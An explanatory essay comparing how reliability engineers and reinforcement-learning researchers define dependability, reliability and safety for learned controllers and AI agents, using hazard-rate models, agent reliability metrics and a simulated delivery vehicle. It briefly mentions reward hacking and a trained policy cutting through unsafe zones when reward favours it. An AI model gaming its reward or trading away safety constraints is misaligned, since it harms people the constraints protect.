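# How reliability engineers and machine learning researchers define a dependable learning agent differently

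## The two communities and the learned controllers they judge

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A thermostat switches the heating on at a temperature somebody chose, whereas a learned controller for a wheeled robot turns sensor readings into motor commands using a rule that an algorithm found by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Two communities ask whether people can depend on such controllers. Reliability engineers have worked for more than seventy years on how to keep complicated equipment running and how to predict whether it will run. Machine learning researchers, especially those in reinforcement learning (training by reward), invent the algorithms that produce the controllers.

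A reliability engineer has to deliver a particular system, such as an aircraft, pump or signalling system, that is fit for service in a particular place and that somebody will have to sign for. A reinforcement learning researcher has to deliver a better training method that other people can apply to tasks its inventor never tried. The engineer therefore treats a single trained controller as the product, while the researcher treats it as a sample of what the method produces.

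### From vacuum tubes to software

IEEE's *Reliability Engineering* describes the field as a branch of systems engineering that aims to ensure products perform their intended functions without failure, for a specified duration and under defined conditions. Engineers made similar measurements before the field had a name. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the technical use of the word to just after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engined aeroplanes by accidents per flight hour.

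An early piece of theory came out of the German V-1 missile. The first ten all failed, exploding on the launching pad or dropping into the English Channel, although the builders had taken care over every part. They called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who showed that good parts were not enough. If a system works only when all of its *n* parts work, and the parts fail independently of one another, then the reliability of the system is the product of theirs:

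R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a system needs all 100 of its parts and each part works 99 percent of the time, the system works about 37 percent of the time. Henney (1956) points out in *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* that for a 400-part system to reach 80 percent reliability, no more than about one part in 1,800 may fail.

Henney edited that book for the US Air Force, and it describes military electronics in the era of the vacuum tube, the glass valve that amplified signals before the transistor. In 1949 about 70 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment was reportedly not working properly. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from the electronics on its bombers. One study group found radar equipment in trouble 84 percent of the time, and the Navy had to keep nine tubes in the supply line for every tube in use. By 1950 or 1951 industry and government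 had realized they were spending more on maintaining the equipment than on designing and building it.

That study group, which a committee of the US Research and Development Board set up in December 1950, recommended that the armed services set numerical requirements for reliability and test new designs thoroughly, in the laboratory and in the field, before authorising full production. These recommendations now look like the founding practices of reliability engineering. A permanent Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE) followed in 1952. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* treats the unreliable tube as the catalyst for the new discipline and AGREE's 1957 report as foundational to it.

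Engineers also wanted to find weaknesses before anything broke, so they adopted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail, the effect of each failure, and what the designers will do about it. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates the method to 1949 but warns that the literature is confused. Some writers credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both already using it by then.

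Software made reliability a harder subject because programs do not burn out or break as tubes do. Every copy of a program has the same mistakes from the first day, and they surface when someone uses the program in a way that triggers them. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, dates the first software reliability model to 1967, a year before a NATO conference where about fifty invited specialists discussed what they had begun to call software engineering. At the conference, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that nobody can establish a program's quality after it is written, because confidence in it depends on how its makers structured it. Two other participants, Llewelyn and Wickens, complained that customers had to buy software "almost as an act of faith", and wanted as many experiments as the required degree of confidence called for. Dijkstra's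 approach is mostly unavailable for a learned controller, since no one designed its inner structure in the sense he meant, so confidence in it has to depend far more on experiment.

Computer builders had their own reliability problem. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, cite an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine that recommended having separate "computers" do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. The first electronic machines had rather unreliable components, so their designers duplicated circuits and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. A research community grew out of this work and called its subject dependability. From 1980, a joint committee of two professional bodies worked on a common terminology. Engineers now most often cite the version in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and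 Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. The term covers reliability, safety, availability, integrity and maintainability.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability researchers use *fault*, *error* and *failure* for three links in a causal chain, although people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday English. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error.

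For example, a warehouse cart that runs on hand-written rules might have a cracked solder joint in its front distance sensor. The crack is the fault, and it stays dormant for weeks because its two sides still touch. Then the cart bumps over a door sill and the contact opens. The cart's memory still holds the last reading, two metres of clear floor, while a pallet stands thirty centimetres ahead. That wrong value is the error. If it causes the cart to drive into the pallet, the cart has failed. The error may not lead to failure, because the cart might be about to stop anyway or a second sensor might overrule the first. Engineers call it fault tolerance when a system is designed to avoid failure despite a fault.

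The chain repeats at every level. The frozen reading was a fault in the cart, but to the company that made the sensor it was already a failure of the sensor. The cart's collision may in turn be a fault in the warehouse, if it blocks an aisle that other carts need. So whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

A learned controller can meet its written requirements and still fail. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system departs from its specification, but also when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that complex systems often fail even though every component meets its requirements, because the components interact in ways that nobody anticipated. They also distinguish safe failures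 from unsafe ones. For example, a train that develops a defect and stops has failed safely.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own words. The *agent* is whatever does the choosing, and the environment is everything that it acts on. At each timestep the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives back a number, the *reward*, which scores what has just happened. The *policy* is the trained rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In symbols, π: S → Dist(A), which means that the policy assigns to each state in the set S a probability distribution over the actions in the set A. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

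G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1

An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and training takes at least hundreds of episodes, often millions. A *seed* is the number that determines which random numbers the training program draws. The program uses them to set the network's starting values, the agent's exploratory moves and often the layout of each episode. Training with the same code on the same task but with two different seeds produces two different policies, one of which may be good and the other poor.

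A *benchmark* is a fixed task or set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The field's ideas are older than its benchmarks and come partly from the psychology of trial and error and partly from the mathematics of optimal control. But the field grew rapidly in the 2010s around a few shared test beds that anyone could download, first Atari video games and then simulated robots. Researchers accepted a new algorithm if it outscored the old ones. Simulation made these comparisons easier to run, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, credit it with an important part in the field's progress, but add that moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot is a research area in itself.

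People in both communities have noticed what this background left out. Xu and Saleh (2020), in *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications*, are reliability engineers who are enthusiastic about machine learning, but they repeat a description of it as applied statistics with "a decreased emphasis on proving confidence intervals", which state how far off an estimate might be. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, are machine learning researchers and are harsher, writing that their field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures". They borrow one from reliability engineering: prevent failures, identify those that happen, and maintain the system afterwards. They were writing mainly about prediction from labelled examples, and by then reinforcement learning researchers were publishing extensively on safety. Brunke and colleagues describe a literature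 that grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years.

### The delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a wheeled vehicle has to carry goods to a goal. It steers by setting the speeds of its left and right wheels separately, each between −1 and 1. There are eight unsafe zones. Driving through one may do no immediate harm, but time spent inside puts the goods at risk, so the vehicle should minimize that time. There is also one obstacle, and hitting it does substantial damage and ends the mission in failure. The positions of the vehicle, the goal, the zones and the obstacle are random.

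The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per timestep, even when it stands still. It must reach the goal before its energy runs out, so it effectively has a deadline of 250 steps.

The agent's only input comes from three rings of 16 range sensors, with the sensors in each ring spaced 22.5 degrees apart. One ring detects the goal, one the unsafe zones and one the obstacle. The policy is a neural network that converts these 48 readings into two wheel speeds. During training, the agent receives reward in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the goal. It loses 0.1 for each step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

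These numbers reflect the developers' judgement that one collision is as bad as a hundred steps in an unsafe zone. Energy appears in neither the reward nor the 48 readings. Training episodes may run to 500 steps, twice the deadline, to give the agent room to explore. The deadline applies only when the team tests the finished policy, in episodes that end when the energy runs out.

A benchmark researcher with this task would train several algorithms on it, each with several seeds, and report which scores best on average. A reliability engineer would take one trained policy and ask how often a vehicle running it will hit something in the building where it will work.

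### Where the division blurs

The example draws on both communities. Imrie and colleagues are assurance specialists who use the vehicle to demonstrate a staged process for building a safety argument. They train and test it in Safety-Gymnasium, a simulator that reinforcement learning researchers built as a benchmark.

Control theorists have worked between the two camps for longer. They start from a mathematical model of the machine and derive guarantees that hold under known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts from data, which lets it adapt to new situations, but usually without those guarantees. Brunke and colleagues try to combine the two approaches, and think the communities need common benchmarks and a common vocabulary. They do need a common vocabulary, because they use the word "cost" differently. Control theorists minimise a "cost" that expresses the whole task and is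 equivalent to reward with its sign reversed. In safe reinforcement learning, "cost" usually means a separate tally of penalties with its own limit.

The engineers also include two groups, safety specialists and reliability specialists. *The History of Reliability and Safety Technology*, a textbook chapter, describes a field that grew together from work in different branches of engineering. Safety specialists weigh the risk of an activity against its benefits, while reliability specialists weigh the cost of fewer failures against the value of better performance. Safety and reliability can conflict. For example, a delivery vehicle that never leaves its starting point avoids the obstacle but makes no deliveries. Still, the two groups share enough methods that "reliability engineers" can refer to both where the difference does not matter.

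The word "safety" causes more confusion between the two communities than within either. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that dependability research treats safety as one property among several, whereas AI researchers tend to use the word for whatever they require of a system. An engineer and a researcher could therefore both call the delivery vehicle dependable and mean such different things that evidence for one claim would hardly support the other. What does each of them claim, and what would show that the claim is true? Do the assumptions behind either answer still hold when the learned controller is an advanced AI system rather than a small vehicle in a simulator?

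## What each means by reliability

Reliability engineers quantify reliability as a probability. The entry *reliability* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. The conditions include how people operate the item, the stresses on it, its environment and any maintenance. Electropedia's entry *reliability of an item* also allows the interval to be measured in operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear.

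Nobody can say how reliable the delivery vehicle is until someone has specified what it has to do, where, and for how long. For example, it might have to reach the goal within 250 steps without touching the obstacle, in one particular warehouse, on every trip of an eight-hour shift. If the owner moves it to a busier warehouse, the old figure no longer applies, even though the policy is the same. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, requires an explicit definition of the function. The example requirement leaves out unsafe zones, so a vehicle could spend half of every trip in them and still meet it.

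### From the hazard rate to R(t)

Engineers write R(t) for the probability that an item has not failed by time t. They often derive it from the hazard rate h(t), the chance of failing in the next instant given no failure so far. Over a short stretch of time Δt, an item that is still working fails with a probability of about h(t)Δt, so

R(t + Δt) ≈ R(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt)

Subtracting R(t) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink towards zero gives dR/dt = −h(t)R(t). The item works at the start, so R(0) = 1, and the solution is

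R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant, λ. Failure times then follow an exponential distribution, with R(t) = e^(−λt) and a mean time to failure of 1/λ. If the vehicle fails once per 1,000 operating hours on average, its probability of completing an eight-hour shift without failure is e^(−0.008), or 99.2 percent. For a 2,000-hour working year, the probability falls to e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. The probability that it lasts 1,000 hours, its mean time to failure, is 37 percent.

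The exponential is the only lifetime distribution with a constant hazard rate, according to course notes from Auburn University. After 900 hours without trouble, an item that follows it is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as it was on the first day. This is a reasonable first guess for a policy that nobody retrains, because a neural network with fixed weights does not wear out as a tyre does. It fails when it meets a situation that it handles badly, so if those situations occur at random and at a steady rate, the failures will too.

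The Weibull distribution lets the hazard rate change:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)ᵏ), with h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)ᵏ⁻¹

Here η sets the time scale (63 percent of items have failed by time η) and k sets the shape. As MathPages explains, the failure rate rises with time if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1, and follows the exponential model if k = 1. Tyres and bearings have a k above 1. A batch of electronics with some badly soldered units has a k below 1, because the bad units fail early and the good ones keep running.

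### Reliability as steadiness

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the word "reliability" to address a different problem, the variability of an algorithm's performance. The quality of a trained policy varies with the random seed, so a comparison of two algorithms may reflect luck. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes metrics for variability within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of one fixed policy.

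In each place they look at both spread and risk. Their measure of spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Their measure of risk comes from finance and is called conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

VaR_α is the value that a fraction α of the results fall below. With α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the worst 5 percent of results.

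| Where the results vary | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes from one evaluation to the next | Average of the worst sudden drops, and of the worst falls from an earlier peak |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range across runs | Average of the worst runs |
| Across episodes of one fixed policy | Interquartile range across episodes | Average of the worst episodes |

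Chan and colleagues applied the metrics to five algorithms for simulated robots and to four variants of one algorithm on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used several of these metrics in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* to evaluate agents that learn to defend a simulated computer network. They trained each configuration 25 times and ran the finished policies for 1,000 episodes. Training was much steadier with sparse rewards, which the agent receives only in a few clear-cut situations, than with the elaborate scoring usual in their field. One sparse reward, a penalty that applied only when the attacker held every machine on the network, also gave steady training, but the resulting agents defended the network poorly.

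An engineer would not call an algorithm reliable based on Chan and colleagues' metrics alone, because the metrics set no level of performance that it has to reach. Chan and colleagues scale them by each algorithm's performance, since better algorithms tend to have larger swings. But the metrics measure everything in units of reward and specify no required function, so they don't define failure.

The engineer wants to know how often the delivery vehicle crashes, but can't recover that from the interquartile range or CVaR. Suppose that one trained policy hits the obstacle in two episodes out of 100. The interquartile range ignores the bottom quarter of the results, so the collisions barely affect it. CVaR at 5 percent is more sensitive to them because it averages the worst five episodes, and two collisions at a penalty of 10 each lower that average by 4 points. But the average would fall by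 the same amount if the vehicle instead spent 40 extra steps in unsafe zones in each of those five episodes, at a penalty of 0.1 a step.

### Reliability as the manner of failing

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the term reliability to AI agents, meaning language models with software around them that lets them browse the web, run code or change a database. It draws four dimensions from what aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries require. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give similar results. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much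 harm that does.

They split these dimensions into 12 metrics, all meant to be independent of accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent gets right. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of those failures.

The February 2026 draft covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, for the machine learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to May 2026. It uses two benchmarks. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the study used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings, and the researchers kept only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that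 had no known errors.

Each agent did every task five times, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into tool calls with 20 percent probability, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a rare disaster might barely change an average.

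Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was merely reworded. They became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

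The consistency metric deserves a closer look, since the draft and the final version calculate it differently. For one task with an observed success rate p̂, the draft took the variance of the pass-or-fail results and divided it by p̂(1 − p̂), the variance that goes with that success rate. The score was 1 minus this ratio. But the draft used the sample variance, which is larger than p̂(1 − p̂) by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs the ratio is therefore always 1.25 unless all five runs agree, the score comes out at −0.25, and the program rounded it up to 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results page, explains the mistake and credits four readers who spotted it. The final version uses the variance of the observed runs and divides by 0.25, the most that any pass-or-fail task can have:

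consistency = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Draft formula | Final formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the draft, an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded two times in five. The blog post's range of 30 to 75 percent for outcome consistency was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The final formula separates four successes from two, but it gives four successes the same score as one, and it scores an agent that fails every time as perfectly consistent. With only five runs, chance can also raise the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because four or five results sometimes agree by chance.

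Researchers deliberately chose a measure that does not simply repeat accuracy, because consistency gives an operator information that accuracy leaves out. Suppose two agents each get 80 percent of 100 tasks right. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks, while agent B has an 80 percent chance on every task. If tasks arrive at random, an engineer gives both a reliability of 0.8 per task. Over many runs, agent A's consistency is 1 and agent B's is 0.36. The operator can find the 20 tasks that agent A fails and hand them to people, so that agent A succeeds on every task it still receives. This is not possible with agent B, which can fail on any task. In an engineer's terms, consistency indicates whether narrowing the operating conditions would raise R(t).

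A nearly useless agent can get a perfect overall reliability score. For example, an agent might succeed on only one task in 100, always the same one and by the same route, regardless of the wording or the state of its tools, and always state its confidence correctly. Its overall reliability score would be 1, but an engineer who sent it tasks at random would put its reliability at 0.01.

The published results contain milder cases of this. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate agent gets 16.7 percent of tasks right and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The agent with the top overall score gets 74.6 percent right and has an outcome consistency of 0.83. The lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent that is right about half the time, roughly as the formula predicts. An agent that improves from 17 to 50 percent accuracy will therefore tend to become less consistent, and one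 that improves from 50 to 75 percent will tend to become more consistent again. Some of the lag between capability and reliability comes from how this metric is calculated. In the engineer's sense, an agent that goes from failing five tasks in six to failing one in four has become much more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. In the blog post, they say that unpredictable failures stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reaches 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and they doubt that agents of this kind are on course to reach that level.

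They also explain why they did not simply use the engineer's definition. It requires a clear notion of failure, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It requires an operational profile, the distribution of situations a system meets in real use, but nobody can list the web pages and requests a general-purpose agent will meet. It also requires stable operating conditions, but the software and people around an agent keep changing. They offer their metrics as working measurements until someone supplies what is missing, and note that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had much theory.

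Pan, Hong and Xie, who are reliability engineers, keep R(t) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues find the conditions undefined, but Pan and colleagues tell the people deploying an AI system to define them by specifying the intended users, the inputs, the tools, the drift to expect, and what counts as failure. They also broaden the required function. An agent fails if it reaches a right answer through invalid reasoning, and succeeds if it notices that it cannot support an answer and passes the question to a person. The resulting claim covers one deployment and needs fresh evidence whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. This approach seems better for a company that knows what job the agent will do, but it is less help to someone comparing general-purpose models with no particular job in mind.

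### Algorithm, policy and system

Much of the disagreement comes from applying the word "reliable" to different things. It can describe a training algorithm, one trained policy, or a whole system in service, and any of these can be reliable while the others are not.

Suppose a team trains the delivery vehicle with ten random seeds. Nine of the policies hit the obstacle on one trip in ten, and the tenth hits it on one trip in 1,000. The algorithm is unreliable by the measures of Chan and colleagues, and a researcher would be right to complain. The engineer may not mind, because only one policy goes into the vehicle and the team can pick the tenth. The team would first need to test that policy afresh, since the best of ten results is partly luck.

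In a real vehicle running that policy, dust on the sensors and occasional motor stalls might together cause one trip in 100 to fail. If these faults are independent of the policy's mistakes, the vehicle completes 0.999 × 0.99, or 98.9 percent, of its trips. It fails about 11 times as often as the policy alone, and further training of the policy would hardly reduce the vehicle's failure rate.

A system can fail even when no single part is at fault. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current and a technician who follows it. Each part seems to have worked, but the repair is wrong. They also analyse 479 events in which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Because these cars were in service, their exposure can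 be measured in miles. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile, and only events per mile is a failure rate.

Bates and colleagues measure the algorithm and the policy separately, with one set of metrics for training and another for the finished agent's worst episodes. Rabanser and colleagues evaluate something between a policy and a system. They test a fixed model together with one version of the software around it, but on a benchmark and without customers or maintenance.

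An engineer can ignore the training algorithm only until the policy is retrained. If the warehouse company trains a new policy on fresh data every month, each policy is another draw from the algorithm, so the variation across random seeds directly affects the service.

### Survival curves for AI agents

The engineer's mathematics can apply to AI agents when someone specifies the function, the conditions and the unit of exposure. Ord (2025) did this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and measured how long each takes a person. It then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, and found that this length had been doubling every seven months.

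Ord treated the length of a task as how long the agent has to survive. If the agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one in four chance of completing two days' work. One would expect a constant rate if a long task consists of many small steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole task.

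The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length at which it succeeds with probability q. The length for 80 percent success should therefore be 0.32 times the length for 50 percent. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's best-performing model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise.

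Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, so the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. For people doing the same tasks, k was about 0.37, which means their hazard rate falls more steeply. Larger models had lower hazard rates throughout but no better k. Ord accepted the correction within days. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he gives 0.6 as the typical k for AI agents and writes that they probably do not have a half-life after all.

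The change in k makes an enormous difference at high success rates. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T₅₀, the Weibull formula gives the length for a success rate p as

t(p) = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

For an agent with a T₅₀ of one hour, the results are:

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Declining hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
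| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

An agent does better on long tasks under the declining failure rate than under the constant one. The same agent succeeds on an eight-hour task 0.4 percent of the time under the constant rate and about 9 percent of the time under the declining one. On short tasks it does much worse under the declining rate, because more of the hazard comes at the start. Each further nine of reliability divides the length of task the agent can complete by 10 under the constant rate, and by about 46 under the declining rate when k is 0.6. If that length doubles every seven months, the next nine takes about two years under the constant rate and more than three under the declining one.

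Hardly any useful task takes a person only 0.07 seconds, so the figure suggests that, if this curve is right, an agent with a one-hour T₅₀ can't do any useful task with 99.9 percent reliability.

A hazard rate can fall because tasks vary in difficulty, even if agents don't get steadier as they work, although Hamilton leans towards thinking they do. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 2. The average rate starts at 1.1. After an hour, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving attempts is about 0.46, even though the rate for each task hasn't changed. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture could bend the curve. METR's data can't easily show which explanation is right, because long tasks also tend to be difficult, and the curve comes from comparing different tasks, not from following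 one task until the agent fails.

The Weibull is not clearly the right curve either. Hamilton compared it with METR's logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide around 50 percent success, where most of the data lie. At 99 percent, Ord says, the Weibull gives a task length one-twentieth of that given by METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because its mechanism is more plausible, but he calls the 99 percent figures deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 such tasks, and METR's set has 170 tasks.

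## What each means by safety

A survival curve counts all failures alike, whether an agent gives up on a task or deletes a customer's records. Safety depends on the difference between these failures. Engineers and AI researchers both care about that difference, but they use the word "safety" to mean different things.

### The umbrella terms are swapped

Avižienis and colleagues treat safety and reliability as attributes of dependability. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment, and reliability as the continuity of correct service. They mean both probabilistically, since no system is totally safe or reliable. They also conclude that dependability is essentially equivalent to trustworthiness, then a fairly new term.

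AI researchers tend to use the words the other way round, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out:

| | Dependability research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the overall goal | Dependability | Safety |
| Meaning of "safety" | One attribute of a dependable system | The property generally required of a system |
| Meaning of "trustworthiness" | Another word for dependability | The means of achieving safety and assuring people of it |

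The swap causes trouble even for people who know about it. Bloomfield and Rushby find "trustworthy" a little anthropomorphic, so they use "dependability perspective" for their own approach, which puts as little trust as possible in the learned parts. They use "trustworthiness", a synonym for dependability, for the rival approach, which tries to make the learned parts themselves deserve trust.

The AI use of "safety" has a separate origin. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine with general intelligence at or above human level could threaten humanity's existence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five technical problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way nobody wanted), overseeing systems whose work is hard to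 check, exploring safely during training, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. An engineer would treat the last of these as a reliability problem, because reliability is always defined for stated conditions.

### Safety as tolerable risk

Engineers usually define safety through risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its definitions from an international guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. For example, the tolerable level for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

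Because risk includes severity, it can rank two systems in the opposite order from reliability. Suppose delivery vehicle A fails on 10 percent of its trips, always by stopping short of the goal without damaging anything, and vehicle B fails on 1 percent, always by hitting a shelf and doing $5,000 of damage. B is more reliable, at 0.99 per trip to A's 0.90, but it does an average of $50 of damage per trip. Even if the owner loses $10 on every missed delivery, A's failures cost an average of only $1 per trip.

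### Safe but useless, reliable but dangerous

The extreme case of vehicle A is a vehicle that never leaves its starting point, so it has zero reliability and no collisions. It would also do very well on Rabanser and colleagues' safety metric, which only counts broken rules and the harm they cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a space agency that always put safety first would never launch anything. Even the motionless vehicle is safe only if nobody is harmed when the goods don't arrive, which might not be true in a hospital.

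A vehicle can meet a bad requirement perfectly, reaching the goal in time on every trip without touching the obstacle. If its sensors don't detect people, their readings won't change when a warehouse worker steps into the aisle. The vehicle could knock the worker down and still arrive on time, and the trip would count as a success.

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their program shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

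Improving either reliability or safety can worsen the other. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

A reliability engineer could answer that this only shows the need for better requirements. Leveson describes a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while leaking toxic material, and calls it reliable but unsafe. If the requirement included "no toxic leaks", the same plant would be unreliable. Avižienis and colleagues would not need to change the requirement, because their definition of failure already covers inadequate specifications. Under that definition, the Mars Polar Lander failed even though none of its parts failed.

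The answer works for whole systems, but it doesn't show that reliable parts add up to a safe system. Somebody also has to think of the leak before they can write it into a requirement. Leveson therefore separates requirements, which come from the mission, such as making chemicals, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of carrying it out, such as not poisoning the neighbours. Safe reinforcement learning researchers make nearly the same distinction when they count cost separately from reward. The delivery vehicle's developers put both into one reward, so the trained policy may cut through an unsafe zone whenever going round it would lose more reward.

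### Is an aligned system a safe one?

Many AI researchers think of safety in terms of *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people value or intend. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this confuses two things that engineers have long kept apart. The argument runs as follows:

1. To align a system is to make its goals and behaviour match human values, including what people intend it to do.
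2. Engineers already have a name for a statement of what a system must do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. They call it a system requirement, so alignment is a kind of system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or property, whatever anyone intended. Much of the work consists of looking for harm that the system could do while meeting its specification.
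4. An aligned system can therefore be unsafe, and a developer who has shown alignment has not shown safety.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car shall move into the lane it needs for its next turn. A safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could move into the lane it needs and still violate the safety requirement.

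The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Calling alignment a requirement proves little, because safety requirements are requirements too, as the example shows. A developer can also include "harm nobody" among the values that a system should match. Khlaaf anticipates this and replies that well-meant specifications still lead to harm, because AI systems are complex, operate at large scale and fail in ways nobody has catalogued, so somebody still has to do the risk assessment. That seems right, and it shows that alignment is not enough for safety. But Khlaaf makes the stronger claim that alignment should not count even as a subset of safety.

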